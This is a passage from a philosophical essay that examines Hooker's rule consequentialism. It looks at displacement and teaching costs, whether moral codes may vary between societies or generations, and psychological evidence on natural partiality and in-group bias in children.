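| Mildly racist society, counting displacement | 60 − 5 = 55 | 100 − 5 − 10 = 85 |
| Either society, leaving displacement out | 60 − 5 = 55 | 100 − 5 = 95 |

If displacement costs count, the racist code is ideal in the deeply racist society. If they don't, the non-racist code is ideal in both.

These numbers give a lot of weight to the feelings of racists. Their resentment, together with the trouble of persuading them, has to outweigh everything anyone would gain from racial equality over a whole generation.

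### Counting more than one generation

The racist code also wins only because the calculation stops after one generation. As with Codes A and B, the displacement cost arises once, but the gain, here 40, recurs. Over two generations in the deeply racist society, the non-racist code produces 200 minus 10 for teaching and 50 for displacement, or 140. The racist code produces 120 minus 10 for teaching, or 110. The non-racist code's lead then grows by 40 with each further generation.

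In general, if a better code gains *g* per generation after teaching costs, and displacing the old code costs *D*, the better code is ahead once the number of generations exceeds *D*/*g*. Here *D*/*g* is 50/40, or 1.25, so it takes two generations. Giving less weight to the future makes little difference. If each generation counted half as much as the one before, the gains over two generations would be 40 + 20, still more than 50.

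Stopping after one generation would also mean that the deeply racist society never changed its code, although any two generations together would gain 30 from the change. Each generation would compare 45 with 55 and keep the racist code, and its children would grow up with the same beliefs and make the same comparison. A consequentialist who cares equally about everyone has no reason to count only one generation, so this is a poor objection to counting displacement costs.

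Displacement costs matter more when the codes differ only slightly. If the better code gained 1 unit per generation instead of 40, it would take 51 generations, or over a thousand years, to come out ahead. Nobody can estimate the effects of a moral code that far ahead, so in practice each society would keep the code it had. But relativism is also easiest to accept in such cases, since few people would mind if two societies had slightly different rules about lending and borrowing.

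Hooker's example is strongest if displacement costs recur. Racist parents may pass on their beliefs before any school can teach children otherwise, and some adults who have given up racist beliefs will return to them. Suppose the cost is 50 in the first generation and halves in each one after that. After two generations, the non-racist code is ahead by only 115 to 110. If the cost stays at 50 forever, the racist code does better by 10 in every generation, and it would be ideal because racists pass on their beliefs so effectively.

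This is a horrible result, but the assumptions behind it don't fit together well. The non-racist code produces its full 100 only if most people have internalized it, and parents who have internalized it will not raise racist children. If society has to argue each new generation out of racism at the same cost as the last, few people have internalized the new code. More likely, the cost falls over time. So when one code is much better than another, someone who counts displacement costs over several generations will usually agree with Hooker about which is ideal.

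### Counting displacement costs for humanity as a whole

A rule consequentialist could also count displacement costs and still have a single code, by adding up the costs in all societies and choosing the code with the highest total value. Over one generation, the racist code is worth 110 to the two societies together and the non-racist code is worth 130. The non-racist code is therefore ideal in both, including the one where most people hate it.

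However, this total depends on how many people are racists. If there were four deeply racist societies for every mildly racist one, the racist code would win by 275 to 265. It would then be ideal everywhere, even in the society where people could most easily give it up. This isn't relativism, because everyone has the same code, but it is worse. The fact that racism is common would help to justify it, and Hooker condemns this kind of justification in his argument about unjustified beliefs.

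So the wish for a universal code does not, by itself, support the new-generation assumption. It gives Hooker a reason not to count displacement costs separately for each society, but he still needs the argument about unjustified beliefs to exclude them from a worldwide total.

The new-generation assumption doesn't guarantee a universal code either. Untaught children in a rich city and in a poor fishing village have much the same nature, but they will grow up to face different problems, and different codes might suit them. Hooker gets a single code by stipulating that the same rules apply to everyone everywhere, and that stipulation needs a separate defence.

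### One rule in different circumstances

A universal code can require different acts from different people. Jenkins (2014), in *On Good People*, imagines a rule that everyone must give a tenth of their income to charity. This rule would make the poor even poorer, so Hooker restricts it to people who are at least moderately well off. A surgeon in Zurich and a farm labourer in Malawi can both internalize the restricted rule, although only the surgeon has to give anything. Similarly, a rule to follow the local traffic laws requires British drivers to keep left and French drivers to keep right.

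Hooker can accept all of this. He objects to a difference like the one between Detroit and Jackson, where the family suffers the same humiliation but only one restaurant owner does wrong. The two kinds of variation are hard to tell apart by their wording, though, because we can write any difference between codes as a condition in a single rule. The rule "Serve all customers alike, unless most people in your state believe that one race is superior" lets the owner in Jackson turn the family away.

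A better test is whether the condition would still be useful if almost everyone had internalized the code. There would still be rich and poor people, so a rule about charity has to distinguish between them. But no state would still have a majority who believed in racial superiority, so the exception in the rule about customers would take effort to teach and bring no benefit. Hooker's calculation would therefore leave it out.

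Many local customs pass this test. People who shared an ideal code would still need to know which side of the road to drive on, and they could still disagree about which gestures were rude. Under the test, moral rules can take account of these customs but not of racism.

Hooker's tie-breaking rule may introduce some further variation, because it favours conventional morality, which differs between societies. Suppose one code requires parents to leave equal shares to all their children, another requires them to leave more to the child who needs it most, and the two codes tie. It could then be wrong to leave unequal shares in one country and wrong to leave equal shares in another. To avoid this, Hooker would have to say whose conventional morality counts. He could also accept the variation, since neither country's code would be worse than the other's.

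### The case for several codes

Some rule consequentialists think Hooker should allow much more variation. Leonard Kahn argued in 2012 that there should be different codes for different groups, or even different individuals, though he keeps Hooker's method of comparing codes by the results of internalizing them. His main reason is that we value making some people better off when nobody is made worse off, so a moral theory shouldn't rule out a second code that would do this. Jenkins reports that Kahn's examples concern populations that have no contact with one another.

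Jenkins develops the argument with the rule about charity. If everyone learns that the well-off must give a tenth of their income, the poor have to learn a rule they never act on. Suppose instead that the rich learn a code with a simple duty to give, while the poor learn a code that doesn't mention charity. Everyone behaves as before, but the poor have one fewer rule to learn. They can use the room to learn a rule that is useful to them, perhaps about how to treat other people's property. This makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

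Jenkins recognizes that this would be difficult in a real society. A teacher would have to sort her pupils by family income and ask half of them to cover their ears whenever she talked about morality. The two codes might create something like a caste system, and a poor child who later became rich would never have learned to give. To avoid these problems, he moves the two groups to distant planets whose inhabitants don't know about each other. He admits that this makes the argument less provocative, since it no longer shows that groups in a world like ours could have different codes.

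People from Michigan and Mississippi traded with each other, served in the same army and stayed in each other's hotels. If the two states had different ideal codes, a woman from Detroit who was turned away in Jackson would have no shared standard to appeal to. Jenkins considers the objection that people with different codes could not justify their actions to each other. He replies that people on separate planets would never need to, but that reply does not apply to two states in the same country.

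His argument also doesn't support a racist code in Mississippi. The codes for the two planets differ because their inhabitants have different resources, not because they started with different moral beliefs. He says that Hooker could stipulate that the cost of overcoming racist beliefs doesn't count. A relativist who did this would ask which code was best for untaught children in each state, and would presumably choose a non-racist code for both.

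Hooker rejects even this milder relativism. He thinks a single code is more convenient, and that rule consequentialism has traditionally appealed to people partly because it views morality as something we share. Jenkins quotes him calling it "paternalistic duplicity" to have one code for an enlightened elite and another for everyone else. Hooker also worries that codes for groups will lead to codes for smaller groups, and eventually to a separate code for each person.

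Kahn replies that relativists have principled reasons to stop before then. One reason comes from the costs that Hooker himself counts. The more codes there are, the harder it is to predict what other people will do, and the less we can trust them. At some point, adding another code will do more harm than good. This is a good answer to the slippery slope argument, but it also means that people who deal with each other regularly should usually share a code. There is so much trade and travel today that this would leave little room for relativism.

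Hooker and the relativists still disagree about isolated groups. A shared code would not increase trust between people who never meet, so Hooker has to rely on the conviction that morality is the same for everyone. Jenkins (2016), in *Rule Consequentialism and Moral Relativism*, grants that this conviction has some weight against the appeal of costless benefits. It is hard to say how much, because few of us have firm convictions about the duties of people on planets that have no contact with each other.

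Dale Miller (2014, 2021) and Timothy Miller also defend versions of the theory in which codes can vary between societies. Both compare codes by the results of teaching them. Timothy Miller writes in *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching* (2020) that Dale Miller prefers to look for the best code for a particular social group, and lets codes vary between cultures and over time.

The focus on teaching suggests one reason for this preference. Paulson reports that Dale Miller thinks moral teaching happens in families, schools, churches and the media. These belong to particular societies, and nobody teaches morality to humanity as a whole, so it seems natural to ask what would be best for each society to teach. But Hooker can reply that schools also teach arithmetic separately in every country, and nobody thinks the right answers should differ.

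Timothy Miller complains more generally that rule consequentialists have not thought carefully enough about where in the theory to put their stipulated assumptions. This is a fair challenge to the words "everyone everywhere". If two societies would each do better with a code of their own, Hooker needs to explain why the theory should stipulate that they share one. His best explanation is that people in different societies have to live together and answer to one another. This works for Michigan and Mississippi, and for most societies today, but it would have had little force for Peru and Norway a thousand years ago.

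A theory can focus on teaching, or give each society its own code, without counting displacement costs. Mulgan, for example, focuses on teaching but leaves those costs out. A relativist who counted them would have to accept the racist code for Mississippi whenever racism there was hard enough to displace. Relativists can avoid that result by leaving the costs out, and still have a different code for each society.

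### Codes that change from one generation to the next

Hooker allows the ideal code to change over time. His formula refers to "each new generation", and Jenkins takes this to mean that we should repeat the calculation for each one. Hooker suggested to him that global warming is a new problem that calls for a change in the code we pass on. As we solve old problems, such as slavery, the rules for dealing with them might become unnecessary. Changes in human nature could also make a different code best.

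Jenkins thinks it is inconsistent to allow codes to vary over time but not between societies. Some societies face problems that others don't, and people alive today differ in empathy and in how well they can calculate. If such differences would justify a new code for our descendants, they should also justify different codes now.

Hooker could reply that we have to deal with our contemporaries but not with people in distant generations. Jenkins objects that we can affect the lives of people in the distant future, and that generations overlap like the strands of a rope. The first objection is weak. We can harm people who will live in 500 years, but they can't make us promises or borrow our tools, so we don't need to share a code with them for the sake of mutual trust. The second is stronger, because a grandmother and her grandson do have to trust each other, and a new code might forbid him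 to do what hers requires.

The problem is smaller if codes change slowly. Paulson argues that we internalize a rule by learning to give ourselves the instructions that a teacher first gave us, and that this helps explain how people can gradually improve a moral code over several generations. If each generation revises only a few rules, a grandmother and her grandson will still agree about most things.

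Hooker could also say that many new problems don't require new rules. A general rule against causing serious harm will apply to carbon emissions once people know the emissions are dangerous. But some problems may need their own rules, and here Jenkins has a point. Teaching medieval children a rule about carbon emissions would have been a waste of effort, and so is teaching children in the desert detailed rules about rescue at sea. The case for a separate desert code is weaker, because some of those children will move to the coast, but Hooker can't dismiss it if he accepts the same reasoning about the Middle Ages.

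The difficulty of identifying the ideal code is another source of variation. Timothy Miller notes that Hooker responded to it by favouring gradual improvements to existing moral codes. The best next improvement depends on where a society starts, so in the 1960s it might well have been different in Michigan and Mississippi. Hooker can avoid relativism by treating these improvements as advice for reformers and using the same ideal code to determine which acts are wrong in both states. If the partly reformed codes determined which acts are wrong, some racist acts would have become wrong in Michigan before they did in Mississippi.

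In most of these cases, the code changes because people face new problems, have learned something or have become able to learn more. If displacement costs counted, it could also change just because people had become less attached to their old beliefs. On the one-generation calculation, the racist code is ideal in the deeply racist society as long as displacing it would cost more than 40. Suppose civil rights activists spent years weakening people's racism, until the cost fell from 50 to 39. Turning away a Black family would have been permissible before that point and would then become wrong. On this calculation, the activists would have been mistaken in thinking that they were protesting against something already wrong.

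## Counting natural partiality but not taught beliefs

One landlord would rather let his flat to his niece than to a stranger who needs it more. Another would rather leave his flat empty than let it to a Black family. Both would find it hard to change. Under Hooker's new-generation assumption, only the uncle's difficulty counts against a moral code that requires the change, because children everywhere start out favouring a few people and teaching them to be more impartial takes effort, whereas the other landlord learned his racism from other people.

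Neither man chose his attitude, and neither attitude exists because it makes the world better. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes to spread, and racism in America suited the people who profited from slavery. Hooker thinks the racist's attitude should not influence the ideal code, so he needs to explain why the uncle's may.

### Beliefs and inclinations

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooker describes the inclinations of untaught children as "natural (non-moral)". His argument about unjustified beliefs excludes ideas that come from other moral theories, and a baby who cries for her mother has no moral theory. We can therefore count the effort of widening her sympathies, unlike the effort of talking a man out of his sexist rules, without giving weight to any rival view of right and wrong.

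This is consistent, but it doesn't cover attitudes that are taught without being moral. Boys in a warlike society might learn to enjoy fighting long before anyone tells them that it is honourable. Hooker's imagined children have had no moral education, but they could still have learned this enjoyment. If the effort of weaning them off it counts against a peaceful code, that code will do worse in the warlike society than elsewhere, which is the kind of relativism Hooker wants to avoid. So he has to exclude everything that children learn from a particular culture, but his argument about rival moral theories excludes only part of it.

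An attitude might also be moral without being taught. Suppose children everywhere resented cheats before anyone had told them that cheating was wrong. A rule against cheating would then be easy to teach, and Hooker would presumably count this in its favour, although the resentment is a moral reaction that nobody has justified. He is therefore relying on a distinction between natural and learned attitudes, which needs a separate defence.

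### Sauchelli's doubts about difficulty

Sauchelli raises the most direct challenge to counting natural partiality. He examines the claim that teaching costs keep the ideal code from demanding too much, and he distinguishes two ways a moral theory can be too demanding. It can require us to be impartial about whom we help, or it can require us to do as much good as possible. A theory that told a woman to maximize her own well-being would let her be as partial as she liked, but she might still find it exhausting. Teaching costs are supposed to limit both kinds of demand.

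Besides the self-denying practices already described, Sauchelli lists cruel ones that people have learned to regard as legitimate, including witch hunts, the Inquisition and the killing of Jews. He thinks it is unclear whether any of them took much effort to teach.

Hooker's view can reject a cruel code even if it costs less to teach than a decent one. A code of witch-hunting might cost 2 units to teach and be worth 20 once accepted, while a decent code costs 8 and is worth 100. The decent code is better because its net value is 92, compared with 18 for the cruel code. Cruel codes are more of a problem for what Hooker says about sacrifice. If children will learn almost anything as long as their teachers start early, most codes cost about the same to teach. The ideal code would then depend almost entirely on how much good each code did once accepted, and it could be far more demanding than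 Hooker expects.

Sauchelli also argues that the cost of teaching a code depends on where it is taught. He draws on recent work by Mulgan, who thinks that large moral changes require people to imagine new ethical possibilities and put them into practice, which nobody can do without inherited moral concepts, public debate and supportive institutions. Sauchelli infers that teaching more concern for future generations might be costly in a society that lacked these things, but that most liberal societies already have them. Teaching the same untaught child would then cost less in one country than in another. Hooker therefore has to say what kind of school he is imagining, because the school has a culture even if the child does not have one yet.

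His most basic objection is that the difficulty of learning a rule may have nothing to do with what we ought to permit. Suppose you spend 15 minutes counting the blades of grass on your lawn when you could have been helping your local community. The community loses very little, and helping would have been only a small sacrifice for you. Most people would say you may count the grass. According to Mulgan's theory, you may do so because teaching people otherwise would be too great a burden, and Hooker's theory has the same implication. Sauchelli finds this explanation strange, because people can find a rule hard to learn for accidental reasons, and he sees no general connection between those reasons and the limits of our obligations.

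The explanation seems less strange once we consider how people would live after learning the rule. People whose conscience forbade even fifteen minutes of idleness would still want to be idle. They would feel guilty whenever they gave in and tired when they did not. Living under the rule would burden them in this way long after the lessons had ended. Similarly, a mother who had learned to treat her daughter like any other child would probably still want to hold her daughter before the others.

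A taught prejudice is different in this respect. A child raised on a non-racist code, with no racists around her, would not spend her life wishing she could turn Black families away. This is a good reason to treat the two landlords differently, whether or not either attitude is a moral belief. But it justifies counting natural inclinations only if they survive moral education, and Sauchelli's examples give some reason to doubt that all of them do.

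### Machery's account of human nature

Sauchelli himself suggests a way to defend Hooker. Perhaps the difficulty of learning a rule matters when, and because, the rule goes against human nature. A moral theory should not require people to do what they cannot do, so a code that clashed with their nature would be defective. This would give us a reason to count natural partiality, and the reason would not apply to difficulties with other sources.

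Sauchelli uses the philosopher Edouard Machery's definition of human nature as the set of traits that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. A few people may lack such a trait, and other animals may share it. Examples include walking on two legs, the ability to speak, fear at sudden noises, and the involvement of both parents in raising children. Traits that differ between males and females do not qualify, because neither form is typical of humans in general. Sauchelli adds self-preservation, some degree of partiality, and limits on our patience and concentration.

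On this account, the uncle's attitude is part of human nature, unlike the racist's. Humans could not plausibly have evolved views about Black tenants in the United States, although they may have evolved a more general suspicion of outsiders.

Sauchelli thinks this only partly solves the problem. One difficulty is that rules apply to particular people, and it isn't obvious why a person's duties should depend on what is typical of the species rather than on their own nature. An unusually timid man might find a duty to intervene in a fight almost impossible to fulfil. Sauchelli considers adjusting the rules to suit each person's nature. He admits that this would make the code implausibly complex, but he prefers that to ignoring the differences. Hooker would surely disagree, because he wants one code for everyone, and a code with a clause for every temperament would take a great deal of time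 and effort to teach.

The other difficulty is that some natural traits do not seem to deserve any weight. Some people are naturally violent, and teaching them to control themselves may take a lot of work. Suppose one code would be the best available if we ignored that work, and another is better only because it requires less of violent people. Sauchelli thinks we should not prefer the second code. He concludes that human nature can make the choice of costs less arbitrary, but that we would still need a way to decide which natural traits should count.

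Rule consequentialists usually answer that a cost can count without being decisive. If teaching people not to hit each other costs 8 units and prevents 50 units of harm, the rule belongs in the ideal code. In cases like this, Hooker can count the violent man's difficulty as a cost and still condemn him.

But some cases will be closer. Suppose a rule against shoving people in queues would prevent 7 units of harm, but teaching it would impose a burden of 8 units because some men shove by instinct. The code would then permit shoving. If the same men had learned to shove from their fathers, the difficulty of changing their habit would be ignored and the code would forbid shoving. An old woman pushed over by one of these men could reasonably object that it made no difference to her whether he shoved by instinct or had learned to.

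Hooker has a better answer to a stranger who would like more of our help. Nearly everyone is partial to a few people, so nearly everyone gains something from a code that allows this partiality. The stranger has a family too, and would find an impartial code as hard to live by as we would. This answer fits the idea that moral rules should be defensible to everyone, which is the motive Hooker gives to Sue. It is less convincing if the stranger is starving, since he gains much less than we do from being free to favour his own family. It does not work for violence, because violent people benefit from a lenient rule at everyone else's expense. If Hooker wants to exclude violent impulses for this reason, he must give up the idea that every natural difficulty counts.

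### What comes back in each generation

The best general defence of the asymmetry is that natural inclinations return in every generation, whereas taught beliefs need not. However well we teach our children to be fair to strangers, our grandchildren will be born no fairer than our children were. But if we persuade a society to give up its belief in caste, and its children never learn that belief, nobody will have to persuade the children out of it.

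Hooker's formula is about "each new generation", so it makes sense that he counts the cost of keeping a code going, which every generation must bear, and ignores the cost of getting it started, which only the first must bear.

This defence does not require natural inclinations to be good or innocent. It also explains why Hooker should exclude a taught taste for fighting, which was a problem for his argument about rival moral theories. It fits his stipulation about genetic changes too, since each generation would no longer have to overcome an inclination that parents could remove for good.

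The defence also applies to violent impulses, since they too return in each new generation. So Hooker cannot use it to exclude them, and the old woman in the queue still has her complaint.

A taught belief can last for many centuries and return in every generation, but only while there are adults who hold it and pass it on. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for hundreds of years, and then the practice largely died out within a few decades. Nobody has found a way to stop babies preferring their own parents. Once nearly everyone had internalized the new code, few adults would be left to teach the belief in caste, but children would still prefer their relatives because that preference doesn't have to be taught.

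Prejudices that children pick up very easily are a harder case. Suppose that children have no innate views about race or caste but are born ready to favour whatever group they find themselves in. Any particular prejudice would then be taught, but the readiness to acquire one would return in each generation. Under a tolerant code, parents and teachers would have to keep working against that readiness, even if there had been no racists for a century. Hooker should count this work as part of the cost of teaching the tolerant code. He can still leave out the work of changing the minds of existing racists.

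The two landlords may therefore have more in common than they seemed to. Part of the racist's attitude could be a natural preference for his own group, which his upbringing directed against Black people. Psychologists would have to determine whether this is so and how large the natural part is.

### What infants prefer

Hooker assumes that untaught children are very partial and have no moral code. Some psychologists think infants already have the beginnings of one. In 2007, J. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character trying to climb a hill. A second character helped it up and a third pushed it down, and the infants preferred the helper.

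Many similar experiments followed, but the original finding has not held up well in the largest of them. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported a coordinated replication with data from 567 infants, aged between about five and ten months, in 37 laboratories. Only 49 per cent of those who saw the climber chose the helper, as we would expect if they chose at random.

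Other evidence is more favourable. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis done in response to such failures, combines 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers up to 32 months old. It estimates that 64 per cent prefer the kinder character, give or take three or four points, which would leave more than a third preferring the unkind one. It found no sign that researchers had left unwelcome results unpublished. But studies with more infants found weaker preferences, so the true figure may well be lower than 64 per cent.

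Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested 141 infants over video calls. In the puppet shows, one character either returned a ball that another had lost or took it away. The infants looked longer at a puppet that always helped than at one that never did. When the puppets acted inconsistently in one of five shows, the results were mixed if that show came last, and there was no reliable preference if it came first. Since one inconsistent act in five can disrupt the preference, infants this age are far from able to judge the people they live with, who also act inconsistently.

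Even younger babies may notice the difference between helping and hindering. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed five-day-old babies videos of moving balls. On one side of the screen, a ball seemed to help another up a slope, and on the other side it seemed to push the other down. Over two one-minute trials, the babies looked at the helping for an average of 46 seconds and at the hindering for 30, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at the helping. In a control condition, the second ball never moved by itself, so it did not seem to be trying to climb. Only 6 of 18 babies then looked longer at the video that matched the helping one. In a repeat of the helping condition with another 18 babies, 14 again looked longer at the helping.

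Five-day-old babies have had almost no chance to learn about helping, so this is some evidence of a natural tendency. But the groups were small, and Geraci and colleagues could not repeat the control condition. They also say it is still an open question whether infants' earliest reactions are moral at all. A baby might look longer at two balls that move together without thinking that either has done anything good.

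It matters little for Hooker which of these studies is right, because preferring a helper is not the same as having a moral code. A thoroughly selfish man would also rather be around helpful people, and he need not feel guilty when he doesn't help. At most, a natural liking for helpers might make it easier to teach children to approve of helping, but it would not show that they were ready to make sacrifices themselves.

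It also doesn't show that infants are impartial. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* describes another interpretation of some of this research, in which an infant who sees one character help another may conclude that the helper cares about that particular character, not that the helper is kind in general. If infants think of help as something people give to those they care about, their view of help is already rather partial.

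### Children and groups

Psychologists have better evidence about children's preference for their own group. Much of it comes from experiments with "minimal groups", which Henri Tajfel devised in the 1970s. He put people into meaningless groups and expected them to show no bias, which would have let him add possible causes of bias one at a time. But they still favoured their own group.

Young children do the same. In *Consequences of "Minimal" Group Affiliations in Children*, Dunham, Baron and Carey (2011) randomly assigned five-year-olds to groups in three experiments with 140 children in total. The children knew of no difference in status between the groups and had nothing to compete for. They still liked unfamiliar children from their own group better, gave them more, and expected better behaviour from them.

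In *Mere Membership* (2018), a review of this research, the psychologist Dunham argues that such effects can't come from anything the children have learned about the groups, because there is nothing to learn. He also thinks these effects make prejudice easier to acquire. Children remember more good things about their own group and interpret ambiguous behaviour in its favour, so a small initial preference can grow.

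If Dunham is right, every generation of teachers has to deal with a readiness to favour one's own group, and a tolerant code is harder to teach than Hooker's remarks about racism and sexism suggest. It does not follow that this readiness is the cause of racism.

Straka, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes in minority and majority race children*, examined whether children who more strongly prefer a randomly assigned group also more strongly prefer their own race. They gave 716 American children aged four to six a green or an orange sticker at random, and asked them to show on a scale of smiley faces how much they liked cartoon children with each colour. Later the children used the same scale for photographs of children of different races. Overall, the children preferred their own colour, but those who preferred it more strongly did not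 have a stronger preference for their own race.

This supports Hooker's way of dividing the costs. If racial preferences were simply group loyalty applied to race, the two preferences should have been correlated. Since they were not, something else was probably involved, such as what the children had learned about the standing of different races. Straka and colleagues cite earlier work in which both Black and White American children expected Black people to have lower-status jobs, which they must have learned to expect. However, a few ratings of cartoons measure a four-year-old's loyalties only roughly, so the study could have missed a real connection.

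Muñoz, Enright and colleagues (2025) cover race in more detail in another report from the same project, *Children's Use of Race in Their Social Judgments*. They studied 666 Black, Latine, Asian and White children. As a whole, the children liked others of their own race better, gave them more and wanted to be closer to them. White children showed these preferences most consistently, while the results for the other groups varied from one task to another. If the preferences came only from a natural loyalty to one's own race, we would expect the four groups to be more alike. The children in the two reports come largely from the same sample, though, so this is not independent support for what Straka and colleagues found.

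Natural partiality may also be weaker in some parts of morality than in others. In *The Development of Intergroup Cooperation*, experimenters put children between four and nine into arbitrary groups and asked them whether to give a resource to another child or throw it away. The children favoured their own group when deciding whether to care for someone, but they were impartial about fairness. If this is typical, it should be easier to teach children to divide things fairly among strangers than to teach them to care about strangers as much as friends. This roughly matches the ideal code Hooker expects, which has impartial rules against theft and cheating but leaves a good deal of room for partiality in deciding whom to help. However, the older children had already had years of lessons in fairness, so their impartiality may be partly taught.

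### Whether any child is without a code

The same problem affects most of this evidence. Hooker wants to know how hard it would be to teach children who have learned no morality, but psychologists can only study children who have been picking up attitudes from adults since birth.

Sauchelli cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks that the human ability to share goals and attitudes develops in two steps. At about nine months, infants begin to share attention and cooperate with another person. At about three years, they begin to identify with their cultural group and conform to its norms. If so, children start to acquire a group's norms almost as soon as they can understand what a norm is. Hooker's untaught children would then have to be younger than three, which is too young to learn most of a moral code.

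Racial attitudes appear at nearly the same time. Muñoz and colleagues cite studies in which White children preferred their own race by age three to five, and a meta-analysis in which prejudice increased between early childhood and ages five to seven. They also report that White children in racially mixed schools may not show the negative attitudes found in all-White schools. So a five-year-old's partiality towards people like herself already depends on where she lives, and any measure of how hard it is to make her impartial would reflect both her nature and her neighbourhood.

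Hooker needs only to be able to estimate what teaching such children would cost if they existed. Minimal groups help, because no child has learned anything about people with orange stickers. But these experiments do not remove culture completely, since a child may have learned from other groups that it is good to stick with one's own side. Straka and colleagues found the preference more clearly in older children than in younger ones, so either a natural tendency takes time to develop or children learn the preference.

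Comparing societies that raise their children in very different ways would help show which difficulties in teaching a moral code are natural, since those are probably the ones that teachers meet in all of them. By this test, partiality to one's family is about as likely to be natural as anything is. How far it could be reduced is much less certain, because hardly any society has tried to reduce it very much.

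### How adults' beliefs change

The other half of the defence is that taught beliefs need not return in a new generation. To test this, we need to know what happens to adults' moral beliefs and whether their children end up with the same ones.

Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), used surveys in which the same Americans were interviewed three times over four years. The third interview helps distinguish a lasting change of mind from a passing one. Someone who gives a different answer in the second interview and repeats it in the third may really have changed her mind, while someone who goes back to her first answer probably just wavered. Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, the answers looked more like adults wavering around settled views than lasting changes of mind. Lasting changes were somewhat more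 common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

Four years is a short time, and small changes could add up over a lifetime. But if adults mostly keep the views they formed when young, trying to change those views has large displacement costs, and it matters more whether Hooker is entitled to leave those costs out.

But a society's beliefs can change without many people changing their minds. Suppose that 80 per cent of people born before a certain year believe that women should obey their husbands, and that 30 per cent of those born later do. When the older group makes up the whole adult population, 80 per cent of adults hold the belief. When it makes up half, 55 per cent do, even if nobody has changed their mind. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is the people born in a particular period.

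A society's attitudes change both when individuals change their minds and when younger cohorts replace older ones. Glenn Firebaugh and Kenneth Davis, in *Trends in Antiblack Prejudice, 1972–1984* (1988), found that both processes reduced prejudice among white Americans. Dawn Baunach, in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006* (2011), attributed about two thirds of the change in American opinion on same-sex marriage to people changing their minds and about one third to cohort replacement.

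These findings support the claim that taught beliefs need not return in each generation. If racism had returned as reliably as a preference for one's own family, replacing older Americans with younger ones would not have reduced it. The replacement did reduce it, even though many of the younger people had been raised by parents more prejudiced than they were. We have no comparable evidence of a society in which each generation was born less attached to its parents than the last.

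They also suggest that displacement costs are often smaller than they look. When a belief disappears through cohort replacement, many of the people who held it keep it until they die, so nobody has to persuade them. The cost falls instead on those who have to teach children a new code while older people still set the opposite example.

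## Who teaches the new generation

Hooker can stipulate that the children in his comparison hold no moral code, but the adults who would have to teach them a new one grew up with the old one. A mother in the sexist society may sincerely want her daughter to be her son's equal and still ask only the girl to clear the table.

Hooker states this objection as a dilemma in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and credits it to John Andrews, Robert Ehman and Andrew Moore. If the teachers have already internalized the ideal code, we need to know how that happened. If they haven't, the ideal code will conflict with whatever they have internalized, and the conflict will have costs. Hooker had already raised the problem in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, where he said that his theory needs "a coherent description" of the people who do the teaching. Neither the book nor the 2023 revision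 of his encyclopedia entry provides one.

Hooker needs to say who teaches the new generation because he wants to keep people's existing moral beliefs out of the ranking of codes. Imagining children without those beliefs would help little if their teachers passed the beliefs on to them.

### Three ways to imagine the teachers

Suppose again that the non-sexist code is better than the sexist one by 10 units in each generation if the teachers believe what they teach. Converting the present adults would cost 12 units. If nobody converted them, their half-hearted lessons and bad example would add 14 units to the cost of teaching the first generation. This extra cost would fall to 7 in the second generation and 3.5 in the third, as people who had learned the code as children took over the teaching. The table shows the non-sexist code's lead in each generation.

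| Teachers at the start | First generation | Second generation | Third generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who have changed their minds, at a cost nobody counts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Adults who still hold the sexist code | −4 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Adults who grew up on the non-sexist code | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Hooker could assume that the adults have already changed their minds, and ignore the 12 units this would have cost. This has some justification, because he leaves out the cost of changing any adult's mind, and teachers are adults. But a father who stopped believing last week in his authority over his wife will probably lapse into his old behavior at times, and his children will notice. Hooker would have to decide how thoroughly the adults had changed their minds, and the teaching cost would depend on his answer.

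A whole society of adults who change their minds effortlessly is also somewhat unrealistic. Mulgan (2009), in *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity*, says it makes little sense for a rule consequentialist to ask what would happen if people acquired a code "as if by magic". Effortless conversion seems to be an example of this. Mulgan thinks the theory should apply to real human beings, who learn their morality from other people.

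If the teachers are instead as they are now, many will dislike teaching children that their own marriages are unjust, and the children will need more lessons because so much of what they see at home contradicts what they are taught. Taken literally, Hooker's wording covers these costs, since he counts the costs of a code to its teachers as well as to the children who learn it. But then displacement costs are counted after all, as teaching costs. The sexist code has lower costs in the first generation because the adults believe in it, which is the kind of influence Hooker wanted to rule out. The relativism he dislikes would also return, because getting a non-racist code taught well would have taken more work in 1960s Mississippi than in Michigan.

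Hooker can avoid both problems by imagining a society in which the code is already established. The teachers and their parents grew up with it, and nobody alive has held any other. The cost of teaching the code still counts, because each new generation has to learn it, but there is no cost of converting people from another code.

### Which teachers Hooker has in mind

Most of Hooker's wording fits a code that is already established. His formula refers to "each new generation" without singling out the first, and Smith reads him as imagining each generation teaching the ideal code to the next. Hooker also counts the cost of maintaining and reinforcing a code, which people can do only once they have it.

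Hooker's stipulation that about 90 per cent of people internalize the code supports the same conclusion. Suppose that 95 per cent of children internalize a code if the adults who bring them up hold it, and 45 per cent if those adults do not. In a society where nobody holds the code at first, 45 per cent of the first generation will internalize it, then about 68 per cent of the second and 79 per cent of the third, with the share continuing to rise towards 90 per cent. A society that starts at 90 per cent stays there, because 95 per cent of 90 and 45 per cent of 10 add up to 90. So we would expect an overwhelming majority to internalize the code where people have had it for a long time, but not in the first generation to learn it. Hooker could insist on 90 per cent from the start, but he would then have to count the extra teaching needed to overcome the adults' influence.

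Some of Hooker's other remarks suggest a society in the middle of a change. He calls the costs of teaching "transition costs", and he says he chose young learners because they have no past mistakes to correct. He also asks how the teachers could have already internalized the ideal code, as if this were hard to explain, but in an established practice they would have learned it from their parents.

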